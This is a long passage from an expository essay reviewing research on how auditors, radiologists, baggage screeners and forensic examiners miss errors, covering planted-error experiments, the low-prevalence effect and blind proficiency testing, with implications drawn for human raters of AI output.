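A misstatement is material if it could change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. A company can therefore publish accounts with many small errors and still deserve a favourable report. Auditors must judge how large an error has to be to count as material. Bernardi and Arnold found that auditors' estimates of this threshold varied with their experience, their firm and their view of the client's integrity, although people who use accounts commonly expect every firm to apply the same threshold.

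Auditors also test samples of transactions instead of checking them all. If 1% of a company's invoices are wrong and an auditor draws 60 at random, there is about a 55% chance that the sample will contain no wrong invoices. In practice, auditors deliberately pick large or risky items, which helps if the errors are where they expect them.

Even when a sample includes an error, someone still has to notice it. In the traditional sequence that Kent, Arnold and Schmee describe, a junior auditor carries out a test, records the evidence and a conclusion in the working papers, and passes them to a senior for approval. The papers then go to a manager and finally to the partner in charge. A second partner from outside the team may also review the main judgments, which is called a concurring partner review.

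### Errors planted in working papers

Most research on accounting errors has counted the errors that auditors detected and recorded in their working papers, according to *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*. Other researchers have planted errors in working papers and asked auditors to review the papers, so that they could also count the errors auditors missed. Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, report that auditors in these experiments rarely found more than half of the errors, even when the papers were highly simplified. The medical reviewers found a smaller share and the programmers in Basili and Selby's study found a similar one, though the errors are too different for a strict comparison.

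These experiments distinguish two kinds of error. A mechanical error is a wrong calculation or a figure copied incorrectly from elsewhere in the file. A conceptual error is a failure of judgment by the junior, such as misapplying a procedure or misreading a test result that called for more work.

Ramsay (1994) found that managers were better than seniors, who rank just below them, at finding conceptual errors but worse at finding mechanical ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one rank lower, between seniors and junior staff. As auditors rise, they evidently get better at finding conceptual errors and worse at finding mechanical ones, or less attentive to them. A count that combined the two kinds of error could hide both changes.

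Harding and Trotman also combined the results of pairs of reviewers. A junior and a senior together outperformed two seniors or two juniors, evidently because reviewers of different ranks were less likely to miss the same errors.

Audit reviewers who concentrated on one kind of error were significantly less accurate than those who looked for everything, in an experiment by Bamber and Ramsay (1997). *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review* tested the auditing literature's earlier advice that each rank should look only for the errors it is best at finding. Half of the 35 managers and 39 seniors specialised, and the rest looked for everything. In a later summary for the Journal of Accountancy, Bamber and Ramsay reported that specialisation did not make review more efficient either, and recommended that both ranks look for everything. One possible reason is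 that noticing one kind of error can help a reviewer find the other, as when a total that looks wrong draws attention to a badly chosen test.

Reviewers may also benefit from having done the work themselves. Carrasco (2016) studied this in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development* because audit firms increasingly send basic tasks to distant service centres, which gives their junior staff less practice. Accounting students who first prepared some basic audit tests later found more of the planted mechanical errors than students who had only reviewed. The participants were students rather than auditors, and the exercise was short, but the result is a reason to worry about anyone who checks a kind of work they have never done, including AI raters.

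### Reviewing outside one's industry

Audit firms organise their teams by industry, on the theory that someone who knows banks will notice more problems in a bank's accounts. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, tested this with planted errors. Seniors and managers working in their speciality each found errors that the other rank tended to miss, but neither rank was effective at finding errors outside it.

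Gold and colleagues report a detection rate in this experiment of 75% for specialists looking at errors common in their industry, and under 50% more generally. The general rate can only be that low if specialists did much worse on less familiar errors, reviewers did much worse outside their industry, or both. The 75% rate also suggests that specialists know which mistakes are typical and where to look for them. That knowledge may be little help with a mistake that nobody in the industry has seen before.

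Owhoso and colleagues also compared real teams with "nominal" ones, made by pooling the findings of a senior and a manager who had worked separately. Real teams working in their speciality found fewer mechanical errors than nominal teams but did as well on conceptual ones. Outside their speciality, they did worse on both. A manager who knows that a senior has already reviewed the papers may rely on that review, especially when the industry is unfamiliar.

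This is some of the most relevant evidence from auditing for people who rate AI output. Qualified reviewers became ineffective when they moved to a neighbouring field, even though the same auditing standards apply in every industry. Some raters have to judge answers much further from what they know. The comparison of teams also suggests that a second rater is more useful if they judge the answer without seeing the first rater's verdict, particularly when neither is an expert.

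### Overconfidence and silence

Audit partners don't seem to know how much their teams miss. Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski (2008), in *Can Audit Partners Predict Subordinates' Ability to Detect Errors?*, asked partners to predict which planted errors managers and seniors would find. The partners were significantly overconfident. Their predictions were worse for conceptual errors than for mechanical ones, and no better for important errors than for unimportant ones. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that reviewers, both junior staff and seniors, were also too sure of their own judgments about errors. The professional programmers in Basili and Selby's study had the same problem.

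Auditors may also find an error and not report it. Gold and colleagues gave more than 190 auditors a case in which they found a probable material error after the review had finished. The auditors were more willing to report it if the office in the case treated mistakes as normal and worth learning from than if it looked for someone to blame. In the blaming office, they were less willing to report a colleague's error than their own. Both effects appeared only for mechanical errors. Answers about an imaginary office are weak evidence of what people do in a real one, but they suggest that a detection rate depends partly on what happens to people who report errors.

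Similarly, NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) describes an experiment in which auditors were less likely to follow up warning signs from data analysis software when they had not helped develop the tests it ran.

### An innocent error and an arranged one

A junior could have made all the errors described so far by accident. In fraud, the preparer knows that an auditor will look at the accounts and tries to make them look normal.

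In 1991, *Effects of framing on auditor decisions*, by Johnson, Jamal and Berryman, compared how auditors handled a deliberate fraud and an honest mistake. Three expert and three novice auditors thought aloud as they worked through two real cases, one of each kind, in which the original auditors had failed to find the problem.

In the honest-mistake case, the company had grossly overstated its receivables, the money that customers owed it. All three experts found the error and none of the novices did. The experts asked whether the company could collect the money, while the novices thought of the receivables as collateral. None of the six had experience in the industry, so the experts' general training was enough to find the error.

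General training did not help with the fraud. Management had manipulated the company's income, and all six auditors at first thought the business was growing. Only one expert and one novice, the two with experience in that industry, worked out that the company was in decline, by reading several clues together as a pattern.

These results are only suggestive, because they come from six people and two companies. If industry experience made no difference, there would be a one in 15 chance that the two people who found the fraud would be the two with experience. The cases also differed in ways other than intent. But the explanation is plausible. An expert's usual questions work well on an honest mistake because nobody has prepared the accounts to withstand them. In a fraud, somebody has prepared the accounts that way, so the auditor needs to know what a healthy company in that industry looks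 like.

### Twenty-four partners and four frauds

*Detecting Framing Effects in Financial Statements* (Jamal, Johnson and Berryman, 1995) describes a later, larger experiment by the same researchers. Twenty-four partners from international accounting firms each carried out a simulated concurring partner review of four cases. The cases described real companies that had committed fraud, but the partners did not know this. In each case, management had misstated the accounts and also created a misleading picture of the company, which the researchers call a frame.

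Many of the partners missed the frauds, and only a few detected them consistently. Seniority and long experience did not guarantee success.

Jamal and colleagues attribute the difference to how the partners handled the information. Some tried several interpretations of the company. They noticed in all four cases that management's description of the company was misleading, but found none of the frauds. Others put the accounts into a standard form and followed the procedure in auditing standards for aggregating questionable items, and found all four. Aggregation matters because a fraud can consist of several items that each look too small to worry about, or have an innocent explanation, but together change the result.

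The partners in the first group had therefore seen through the company's story but could not say what was wrong with the accounts. A person rating an AI's answer can likewise suspect it because it seems too neat, but a developer learns little from that suspicion unless the rater can find the faulty step.

### Reasoning about the preparer's motives

Jamal, Johnson, Berryman and a colleague later offered another explanation of the partners' success. An individual auditor detects few frauds in a career and so has little chance to learn from practice, but everyone has experience of deception in daily life. On this account, the successful partners applied that general experience to auditing. When they noticed an inconsistency, they considered what management wanted and what it could have done to the accounts to get it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour, from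 an agent's beliefs and goals, the intentional stance.

Suppose a company's stock of unsold goods is growing much faster than its sales. An auditor thinking about honest mistakes may conclude that the company ordered too much. One thinking about motives will notice that overstating the stock also raises reported profit and that management needs a good year to renew a loan, and so will have a reason to find out whether the goods exist.

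To test the theory, the researchers wrote a computer program that followed this reasoning, and it detected the frauds. They then introduced faults into its knowledge of accounting to imitate each partner. The resulting versions reproduced 84 of the 96 outcomes (24 partners with four cases each). Because the researchers chose the faults by looking at the mistakes each partner had made, this match shows only that the theory could explain the results. Another theory might fit them equally well.

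If the successful partners succeeded by following a standard procedure, firms could simply require it, but if they did so by thinking about motives, firms would have to train auditors to make that a habit, which is presumably harder. Too few partners succeeded for the experiment to show which explanation is right, and the same partners may have done both. Either way, they needed a sound knowledge of accounting as well as suspicion.

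A simpler approach is to tell auditors what deception sounds like. *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* reports an experiment in which 31 experienced auditors judged chief executives' answers to questions from financial analysts. Some of the companies had committed fraud. A randomly chosen group of the auditors learned beforehand that signs of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of saying what one doesn't believe, can reveal a lie. According to the University of Illinois, this raised their accuracy in spotting fraud from 43% to 70%.

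Auditors without the instruction judged honest companies more accurately than fraudulent ones, as one would expect if they needed a lot of evidence before concluding that someone was lying. The instruction may only have lowered the amount of evidence they required. But the instructed auditors also described the warning signs at fraudulent companies more fully, so they had probably learned something about where to look.

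### Working without a client

Every case in the partners' experiment contained a fraud, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. It favored partners who suspected everybody, although they would cause problems for honest clients in real audits. The 1991 experiment also used problems that real auditors had already missed, which makes them harder than average.

The participants also worked only from documents, so they couldn't question the finance director, ask a bank to confirm a balance or visit a warehouse. These steps can expose a fraud that the documents don't reveal, so auditors in the field may do better than the partners did. But a dishonest finance director can also use a meeting to explain away whatever the auditor has noticed. The lack of a client matters least for the concurring partner review, which is also mostly a review of documents in practice, although a real reviewer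 can question the partner in charge.

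## Experiments on rare targets

Every case the audit partners saw was a fraud, but in normal work a partner may go years without seeing one. Psychologists have studied how such rarity affects people, mostly by asking them to find objects in pictures, where the experimenter can set exactly how often a target appears. People usually miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect.

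### From half the bags to one in a hundred

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, roughly simulated airport baggage screening. People looked at overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects on a noisy background and said whether any of the objects was a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays had one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They almost never reported a tool that wasn't there (0.03% of the time), although the incentives encouraged them to report tools.

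Some of these misses happened because people pressed the wrong key by accident. Someone who has pressed "no" a hundred times in a row may press it again out of habit, and people who could take back their last answer caught many such mistakes. But in a harder search, through X-ray images of luggage, people missed rare targets more often than common ones even when they had to slow down and could correct their answers.

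Airport screeners also miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested people who had just finished their training. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners searched five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which were common only in the fourth set. They found a larger share of the threats in that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, when threats were rare again. Practice may also have helped, because the fifth set came last.

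A particular flaw can also be rare where flaws in general are common. Mitroff and Biggs, at Duke University, analysed searches from a smartphone game called Airport Scanner, in which players look for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Half of the searches contained an illegal item, so the players' overall vigilance can't explain the difference, as Mitroff told Medical Xpress (2013). But players had much less practice with the rarest items, and some of those may have been harder to see. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that raters who catch plenty of errors would also catch an unusual one.

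### Cancers slipped into a screening practice

The best evidence from real work comes from a hospital in Boston. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) collected 50 mammograms that showed a cancer and 50 from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years. Over nine months, the researchers gave the mammograms invented names and records and added them one at a time to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. Each image went to a single radiologist. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case.

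Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study.

| | Ordinary work (cancer in about 1% of cases) | Study session (cancer in 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

In their ordinary work, the radiologists had missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the session, all six readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So the cancers were visible to people with this training.

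Evans and colleagues admit that prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings. They argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that this would have worked against the result. But radiologists in the clinic may have been interrupted or pressed for time, and in the session nobody had to worry about alarming a healthy woman. A cleaner experiment is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice if half the women in a screening programme suddenly had cancer, and reading thousands of healthy cases in a laboratory would take far too long.

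The researchers chose the cases to cover a range of difficulty, and some were older images that a radiologist had originally passed as healthy, so the 30% is not an estimate of how many cancers the practice normally misses. The comparison between settings is more informative because the images were the same.

### The best criterion when flaws are rare

A checker who knows that flaws are rare has a good reason to demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory gives the exact amount. Put the evidence on a scale where sound items average 0, flawed items average d′, and both groups follow a normal curve with a spread of 1. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the checker should report a flaw whenever the item is more likely to be flawed than sound. For an item with evidence x and a prevalence of p, that means whenever

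p × exp(−(x − d′)²/2) > (1 − p) × exp(−x²/2)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

x − d′/2 > ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

The midpoint between the two averages is d′/2, so the right-hand side is how far above the midpoint the best criterion lies. It is zero when half of the items are flawed and rises as flaws become rarer. For a checker with a d′ of 2, the results are:

| Prevalence | Best criterion, above the midpoint | Flawed items missed | Sound items flagged | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
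|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 54% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 90% | 0.05% | 0.9% |

This checker is equally skilled in every row and never gets tired or careless. At 1% prevalence, the checker still misses nine flaws in ten, because almost everything that looks suspicious is sound. A clean report lowers the chance of a flaw only from 1% to 0.9%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is k times as bad, the odds (1 − p)/p in the formula have to be divided by k. At 1% prevalence, a checker who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should go back to the midpoint and will miss only 16% of targets. People who check for cancer, bombs or dangerous advice from an AI system usually do think misses are much worse. But an organisation that counts every disagreement a rater has with the majority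 as a mistake gives raters a strong reason to avoid false alarms.

In the 2005 experiment, people missed 30% of the tools at 1% prevalence rather than 90%, but the tools were also much easier to tell from other objects. The hits and false alarms suggest a d′ of about 4, although it is hard to estimate from so few false alarms. An ideal observer with that d′ would miss about 2%, 7% and 20% at the three prevalences, but people missed 7%, 16% and 30%. Part of the gap is probably because the ideal observer looks at everything and never presses the wrong key.

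Judging by their results, the Boston radiologists set their criterion only about 0.4 higher in the clinic than in the session, whereas the formula recommends a rise of nearly 3 at their level of skill. This comparison holds however bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, as long as that was the same in both settings. If the two errors were equally bad, an ideal observer in the clinic would have reported almost nobody and missed nearly every cancer. The radiologists' criterion there would be about right for someone who thought missing a cancer was 80 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.

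A stricter criterion doesn't account for all of the radiologists' extra misses in the clinic either. Their d′ works out at about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session. If d′ had stayed at 1.4 and only the criterion had changed, misses would have fallen from 30% in the clinic to about 23% in the session, but they fell to 12%. With 50 cancers, the difference in d′ could easily be chance, or the radiologists may have looked less thoroughly in the clinic.

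### Giving up sooner

People searching a picture have to decide when to stop. Wolfe compares this to looking in a kitchen drawer, according to the medical trade site DOTmed. You will search for a long time for a can opener that you know you keep there, but you won't make much effort if somebody says there is a gold nugget in the drawer. People who stop early can miss a target they would have recognised if they had kept looking.

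A stricter criterion reduces false alarms because people reject more of the suspicious objects they look at. Early quitting can also reduce false alarms, because people can't mistake an object for a target if they never look at it. Experimenters therefore need response times and eye movements to distinguish the two. Early quitting shortens the time people spend on pictures with no target, and eye movements show which objects they looked at.

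In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) changed how often targets appeared. As targets became rarer, people used a stricter criterion for reporting one and gave up sooner on pictures without a target. Their sensitivity (d′) stayed the same, as did the time they took to find a target that was there. The researchers concluded that prevalence affects both the criterion for judging each object and the point at which people stop looking, so a change in one overall criterion can't explain the results.

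They also tested very common targets. DOTmed reports that when prevalence rose from 50% to 98%, false alarms among 12 people rose from 15% to 58%. According to the abstract, quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), people did not say "yes" any faster, which they should have done if they had simply become hasty.

Studies of eye movements support early quitting. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare. But the balance between the mechanisms probably depends on the task. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes misses in moving displays to the amount of evidence people need, not to early quitting.

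People stop searching early when targets are rare, and also when they are used to finding targets quickly. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (2022), researchers tracked people's eyes and secretly added targets to the display partway through the search. When the targets appeared early, people usually found them quickly, and they also gave up sooner on displays with no target, by more than three seconds (25%) in one condition. If the same is true of reading, a rater who is used to finding obvious errors within a minute may stop too soon on an answer whose only error is subtle.

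Looking longer doesn't always help, however. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* summarises two studies in which 22 experienced radiologists read sets of 30 chest X-rays. Half the images in every set were abnormal, but the researchers told the radiologists to expect nine, 15 or 22. The radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on a normal image when they expected few abnormal ones, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected many. Yet Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, report that earlier eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays found no difference in accuracy. Even the lowest rate the radiologists were told to expect, 30%, is far above the prevalence in screening, so these studies provide little evidence about what happens when almost every image is normal.

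### When rarity makes no difference, or makes people less strict

The best-known contrary result also comes from radiology. In a laboratory experiment by Gur and colleagues (2003), prevalence did not change radiologists' accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve. This area is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen diseased image more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. It doesn't depend on where readers set their criterion for calling an image diseased, so the experiment could have found no change even if the radiologists missed many more cases. Evans and colleagues report that Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence had shifted with prevalence, as one would expect if their criterion had changed. The experiment is therefore evidence that radiologists can tell diseased images from healthy ones equally well when disease is rare,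 but it doesn't show that they miss no more cases.

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports another exception, which is harder to explain away. Ten radiologists looked for several types of lesion with prevalences between 2% and 40%, and they missed the most common type most often. That type may have been harder to see, but the study still shows that differences in difficulty can outweigh the effect of prevalence.

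*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, and its results fit this reading of Gur's experiment. On average, people's criterion for reporting a target was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity did not change reliably, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

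The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right, but most people who check things at work don't find out straight away, if ever. Without feedback, the shift can even reverse. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 10%, without warning. The same people became less willing to call a doubtful dot blue when they got feedback after each answer, and more willing when they got none.

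Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback changes what people notice. With feedback, people see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and correct for it. Without feedback, they can notice only that they keep saying "no", and they may compensate by saying "yes" more. This shift towards "yes" is less dependable. When people judged shapes instead of colours, it disappeared if they had done the feedback condition first, apparently because they kept the strict criterion they had learned there.

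Expertise may also matter, despite the average result. In *Hip fracture or not* (2023), medical practitioners looked for fractures in X-rays. When fractures were rare, radiologists and orthopaedic specialists became less likely to report one, while practitioners from other fields, such as dentists and paediatricians, became more likely to. Raters working outside their own field may likewise report too many errors rather than too few.

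### Remedies

In 2007, Wolfe and several colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, these included making people respond more slowly, having two people search together, and mixing in other targets that were common. The only method that helped was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. People then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary search that followed, without feedback, but also raised more false alarms.

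The experiment with new airport screeners used the same method. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) noted that nobody had yet tried it in radiology, where the extra false alarms would mean calling back more healthy patients for tests. A laboratory study, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, has since compared two approaches, adding targets and screening every image twice. People found more of the targets when the researchers added extra ones, but their false alarms almost tripled, and their sensitivity was no better than with double screening.

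A remedy that only loosens the criterion can still be worth the extra false alarms, for example when a miss would let a dangerous error into a system's training and a false alarm would take up ten minutes of somebody's time. But it won't help checkers who couldn't recognise the error anyway, like most of the programmers who missed the negative number of holidays.

Payoffs can also loosen the criterion. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same, but prevalence had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. Another approach is to mislead people about their performance. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which people reported too many cancers after feedback exaggerated how many they had missed. *Intrinsic motivation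 and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) also found that false feedback helped. Raters would presumably soon stop believing an employer who lied about their results.

Whether a second look helps depends on why the first one failed. *Errors in visual search* (2024) found that people missed easy-to-see targets almost at random, so another look had a good chance of finding them, but they were more likely to miss the same hard-to-see targets again. Drawing people's attention to the kind of target they tended to overlook helped somewhat.

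Software can draw attention in this way, but people can still miss targets. The mammograms in the Boston experiment already carried marks from a program that points out suspicious areas. Caruso and colleagues list such programs, and cues from newer AI systems, among the factors that can change the prevalence effect, but their analysis didn't measure how much difference either one makes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) still calls the effect particularly stubborn.

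### From pictures to arguments

The argument for a stricter criterion applies to anyone who judges uncertain evidence and knows that flaws are rare, whether or not the evidence is a picture. A reader checking a proof or a medical answer can also stop too early, following the first few steps closely and skimming the rest. Motor errors should matter much less in a task that takes several minutes and ends with a written explanation.

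The prevalence effect could be smaller or larger in reading than in visual search. A person who looks straight at a gun in an X-ray will usually recognise it, but a reader can go over a false step several times and find nothing wrong. Many misses in reading may therefore come from low sensitivity, which prevalence doesn't seem to change. But checking each step of an argument takes far more effort than looking at another object in a bag, so readers have more to gain by stopping early.

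The closest thing to a test on text is an experiment by Levari and colleagues (2018), which Lyu and colleagues summarise. People read proposals for scientific experiments and judged whether they were ethical. As unethical proposals became rarer, people became more willing to call doubtful ones unethical. They were not looking for a hidden mistake, so the result may not apply to errors of fact or logic. If it does, raters who never learn whether they were right may respond to better AI answers by objecting to smaller things, while still missing serious errors that are hard to find.

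The experiments on manuscripts, code and accounts described so far can't settle this, because none of them varied the proportion of flawed items. A direct test would give two groups of raters the same flawed answers, mixed with a few sound ones for one group and with hundreds for the other. It would need to count false alarms as well as misses, and to withhold feedback if the raters would not get any at work.

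## Blind tests hidden in routine work

The Boston radiologists may have missed fewer cancers in the study session partly because they knew they were being tested. That possibility matters to forensic laboratories, which examine evidence for the police and the courts. Most of these laboratories check their staff's work only with declared tests, according to *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020).

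### How a declared test can flatter the checker

People may take more care with a sample when they know it is a test. Mejia and colleagues cite research in which examiners spent extra time on test samples. The test may also be easier than the real work. *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, by Gardner, Kelley and Pan, found that declared fingerprint tests contained high-quality prints and that examiners thought the tests relatively easy. *How do latent print examiners perceive proficiency testing?* (Kelley, Gardner and colleagues, 2020) found that the test items examiners considered most like real casework were also the hardest. The *Interpol review of fingermark composition and visualization 2022-2025* summarises a European project that bought commercial tests and found that their difficulty still did not match that of real cases.

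Declared tests also tend to cover only part of the work. A fingerprint examiner might only have to say whether two prints match. In a real case, somebody first has to find a print on a crowbar, decide whether it is clear enough to use, and search a database for its owner. Declared tests are also unlikely to catch an examiner who reports results without doing the analysis, because that examiner will presumably do it properly when the sample is known to be a test. Mejia and colleagues call blind testing one of the few methods that can detect misconduct.

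### Drug-testing laboratories

Mejia and colleagues describe two studies from the 1970s, of 24 and 10 drug-testing laboratories, that compared declared samples with blind ones. In both studies, the laboratories missed more drugs in the blind samples. The 24 laboratories also reported more drugs that weren't there in the blind samples, which suggests that they were less careful with routine work. The 10 laboratories reported fewer, so they may just have required more evidence before reporting a drug.

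The best-known study of this kind is *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), by Hansen, Caudill and Boone of the US Centers for Disease Control. Thirteen laboratories tested urine for 262 clinics that treated heroin addiction with methadone. The clinics sent in prepared samples as if they came from patients. The error rates, from the best laboratory to the worst, were:

| Drug | Missed when present | Reported when absent |
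|---|---|---|
| Barbiturates | 11–94% | 0–6% |
| Amphetamines | 19–100% | 0–37% |
| Methadone | 0–33% | 0–66% |
| Cocaine | 0–100% | 0–6% |
| Codeine | 0–100% | 0–7% |
| Morphine | 5–100% | 0–10% |

The laboratories' miss rates for samples containing cocaine ranged from 0% to 100%. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests. These extremes don't show how a typical laboratory performed, and the equipment is now 40 years out of date. US federal rules have since made blind testing compulsory for laboratories in the federal workplace drug-testing programme.

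Knowing about the test seems to have affected laboratories more than it affected the journal reviewers in Godlee's trial, where a large effect was unlikely. One plausible reason is that a laboratory can improve its result just by taking more care, for example by running a sample again. Extra effort helps a reviewer much less if they don't recognise the flaw.

### How Houston hides its tests

A blind test needs a realistic case, a way to add it to the workflow without staff noticing, a known answer to score against, and a rule for what happens when someone makes an error. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, started running blind tests in September 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the tests work.

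Most of the cases come from the center's Quality Division, which is separate from the laboratory sections and reports directly to senior management. Its staff take a false name from a website, pick a street address from an online map and get an incident number from the police records system. They buy blood with a known alcohol content and use drugs that the police were about to destroy. Five sets of staff fingerprints are in the local police database under false names.

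The staff then take the item to the police property room, where it gets a barcode like any other evidence. The request for analysis carries the name of a real police officer who has agreed to take part. The staff tell the officer about each test so that he won't reveal it if an analyst calls with a question. Only the Quality Division can see in the laboratory's software which cases are tests. By 2018, the target was for blind tests to equal 5% of each section's monthly casework.

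Analysts had completed 861 of these hidden cases by the end of 2018:

| Section | Completed | Recognised as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol and drugs (toxicology) | 381 | 13 |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 |
| Phones, audio and video | 14 | 0 |

They recognised 51 of them, or about 6%. Some forms had handwriting too neat for a police officer, so the staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. One crowbar had prints in places where nobody would normally hold it. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples gave almost identical readings. An examiner correctly identified one gun as a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

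An analyst who spots a test gets a Starbucks gift card, and one who wrongly reports a real case as a test pays a dollar. The reward encourages analysts to report their suspicions, which helps the Quality Division make better test cases. But Hundl and colleagues concede that it also made analysts overly alert to tests, and an analyst looking for signs of a test may treat an ordinary case differently. The 6% also leaves out anyone who suspected a test but didn't report it.

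### What counts as an error

Hundl and colleagues report that analysts completed every case satisfactorily, whereas journal reviewers missed about two thirds of the planted errors. Measuring blood alcohol is much more standardised than judging a manuscript, and the analysts' score also depends on what the laboratory counts as satisfactory.

Sometimes the unexpected result was the test maker's fault. An analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine, because the Quality Division had contaminated the sample. In another case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work on a drug package, and the drug analysis they went ahead with made that work impossible. The police would probably have called this an error, even though the drug analysis was sound. The laboratory added a third check of the box.

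Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021), in *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, analysed 376 fingerprints from 144 blind test cases in Houston. Examiners judged 92% of the prints good enough to search in the database and never attributed one to the wrong person. But they reported no match for 41% of the prints even though the right person was in the database, according to *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), a summary by CSAFE, a federally funded research centre.

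Most of those misses happened because the software never showed examiners the right person. When that person was in the database, only 41.7% of searches put them on the list of candidates that examiners see. When the right person was on the list, examiners overlooked them only twice. Houston's rule counts a case as satisfactory if the software never offered the right candidate. This is fair to the examiner, but the detective still loses the lead when told there was no match. A declared test that supplies both prints would not have revealed this problem.

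Wrong "no match" results were also more common for less clear prints. They occurred for 28% of the prints that software rated good for clarity, 43% of those rated middling and 52% of those rated poor. A laboratory that tested its staff only on good prints would therefore greatly overestimate their accuracy.

### Inconclusive answers

Firearms examiners compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and on cartridge cases, the metal shells that hold the powder. They can report that the same gun fired two items (an identification), that different guns did (an elimination), or that they can't tell. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report the results of 51 blind cases. Leaving out items that were unfit for comparison or had no known answer, they were:

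| Truth | Comparisons | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 (69%) | 119 (31%) | 0 |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 (26%) | 106 (74%) | 0 |

Neuman and colleagues don't count inconclusive answers as errors. They argue that some items don't carry enough information, and that forcing examiners to choose would produce mistakes. That is reasonable, but under this rule an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have made no errors, unless a manager objected that the marks were clear enough to support a conclusion.

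The table shows no false identifications in 143 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Counting only the 37 pairs on which examiners reached a definite answer raises the limit to about 8%. Both limits are too low, because the comparisons came from only 51 cases and many involved the same items.

Examiners comparing cartridge cases answered "inconclusive" for 5% of the pairs from the same gun and 66% of the pairs from different guns, so in these tests an inconclusive answer was fairly strong evidence that the guns were different. Neuman and colleagues explain that examiners need more evidence to conclude that the guns were different, because damage or a different brand of ammunition can make marks from one gun look different. A court that treats "inconclusive" as no evidence could be ignoring evidence that helps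 the defendant. The same problem would arise in scoring people who rate AI work and are allowed to answer "can't tell".

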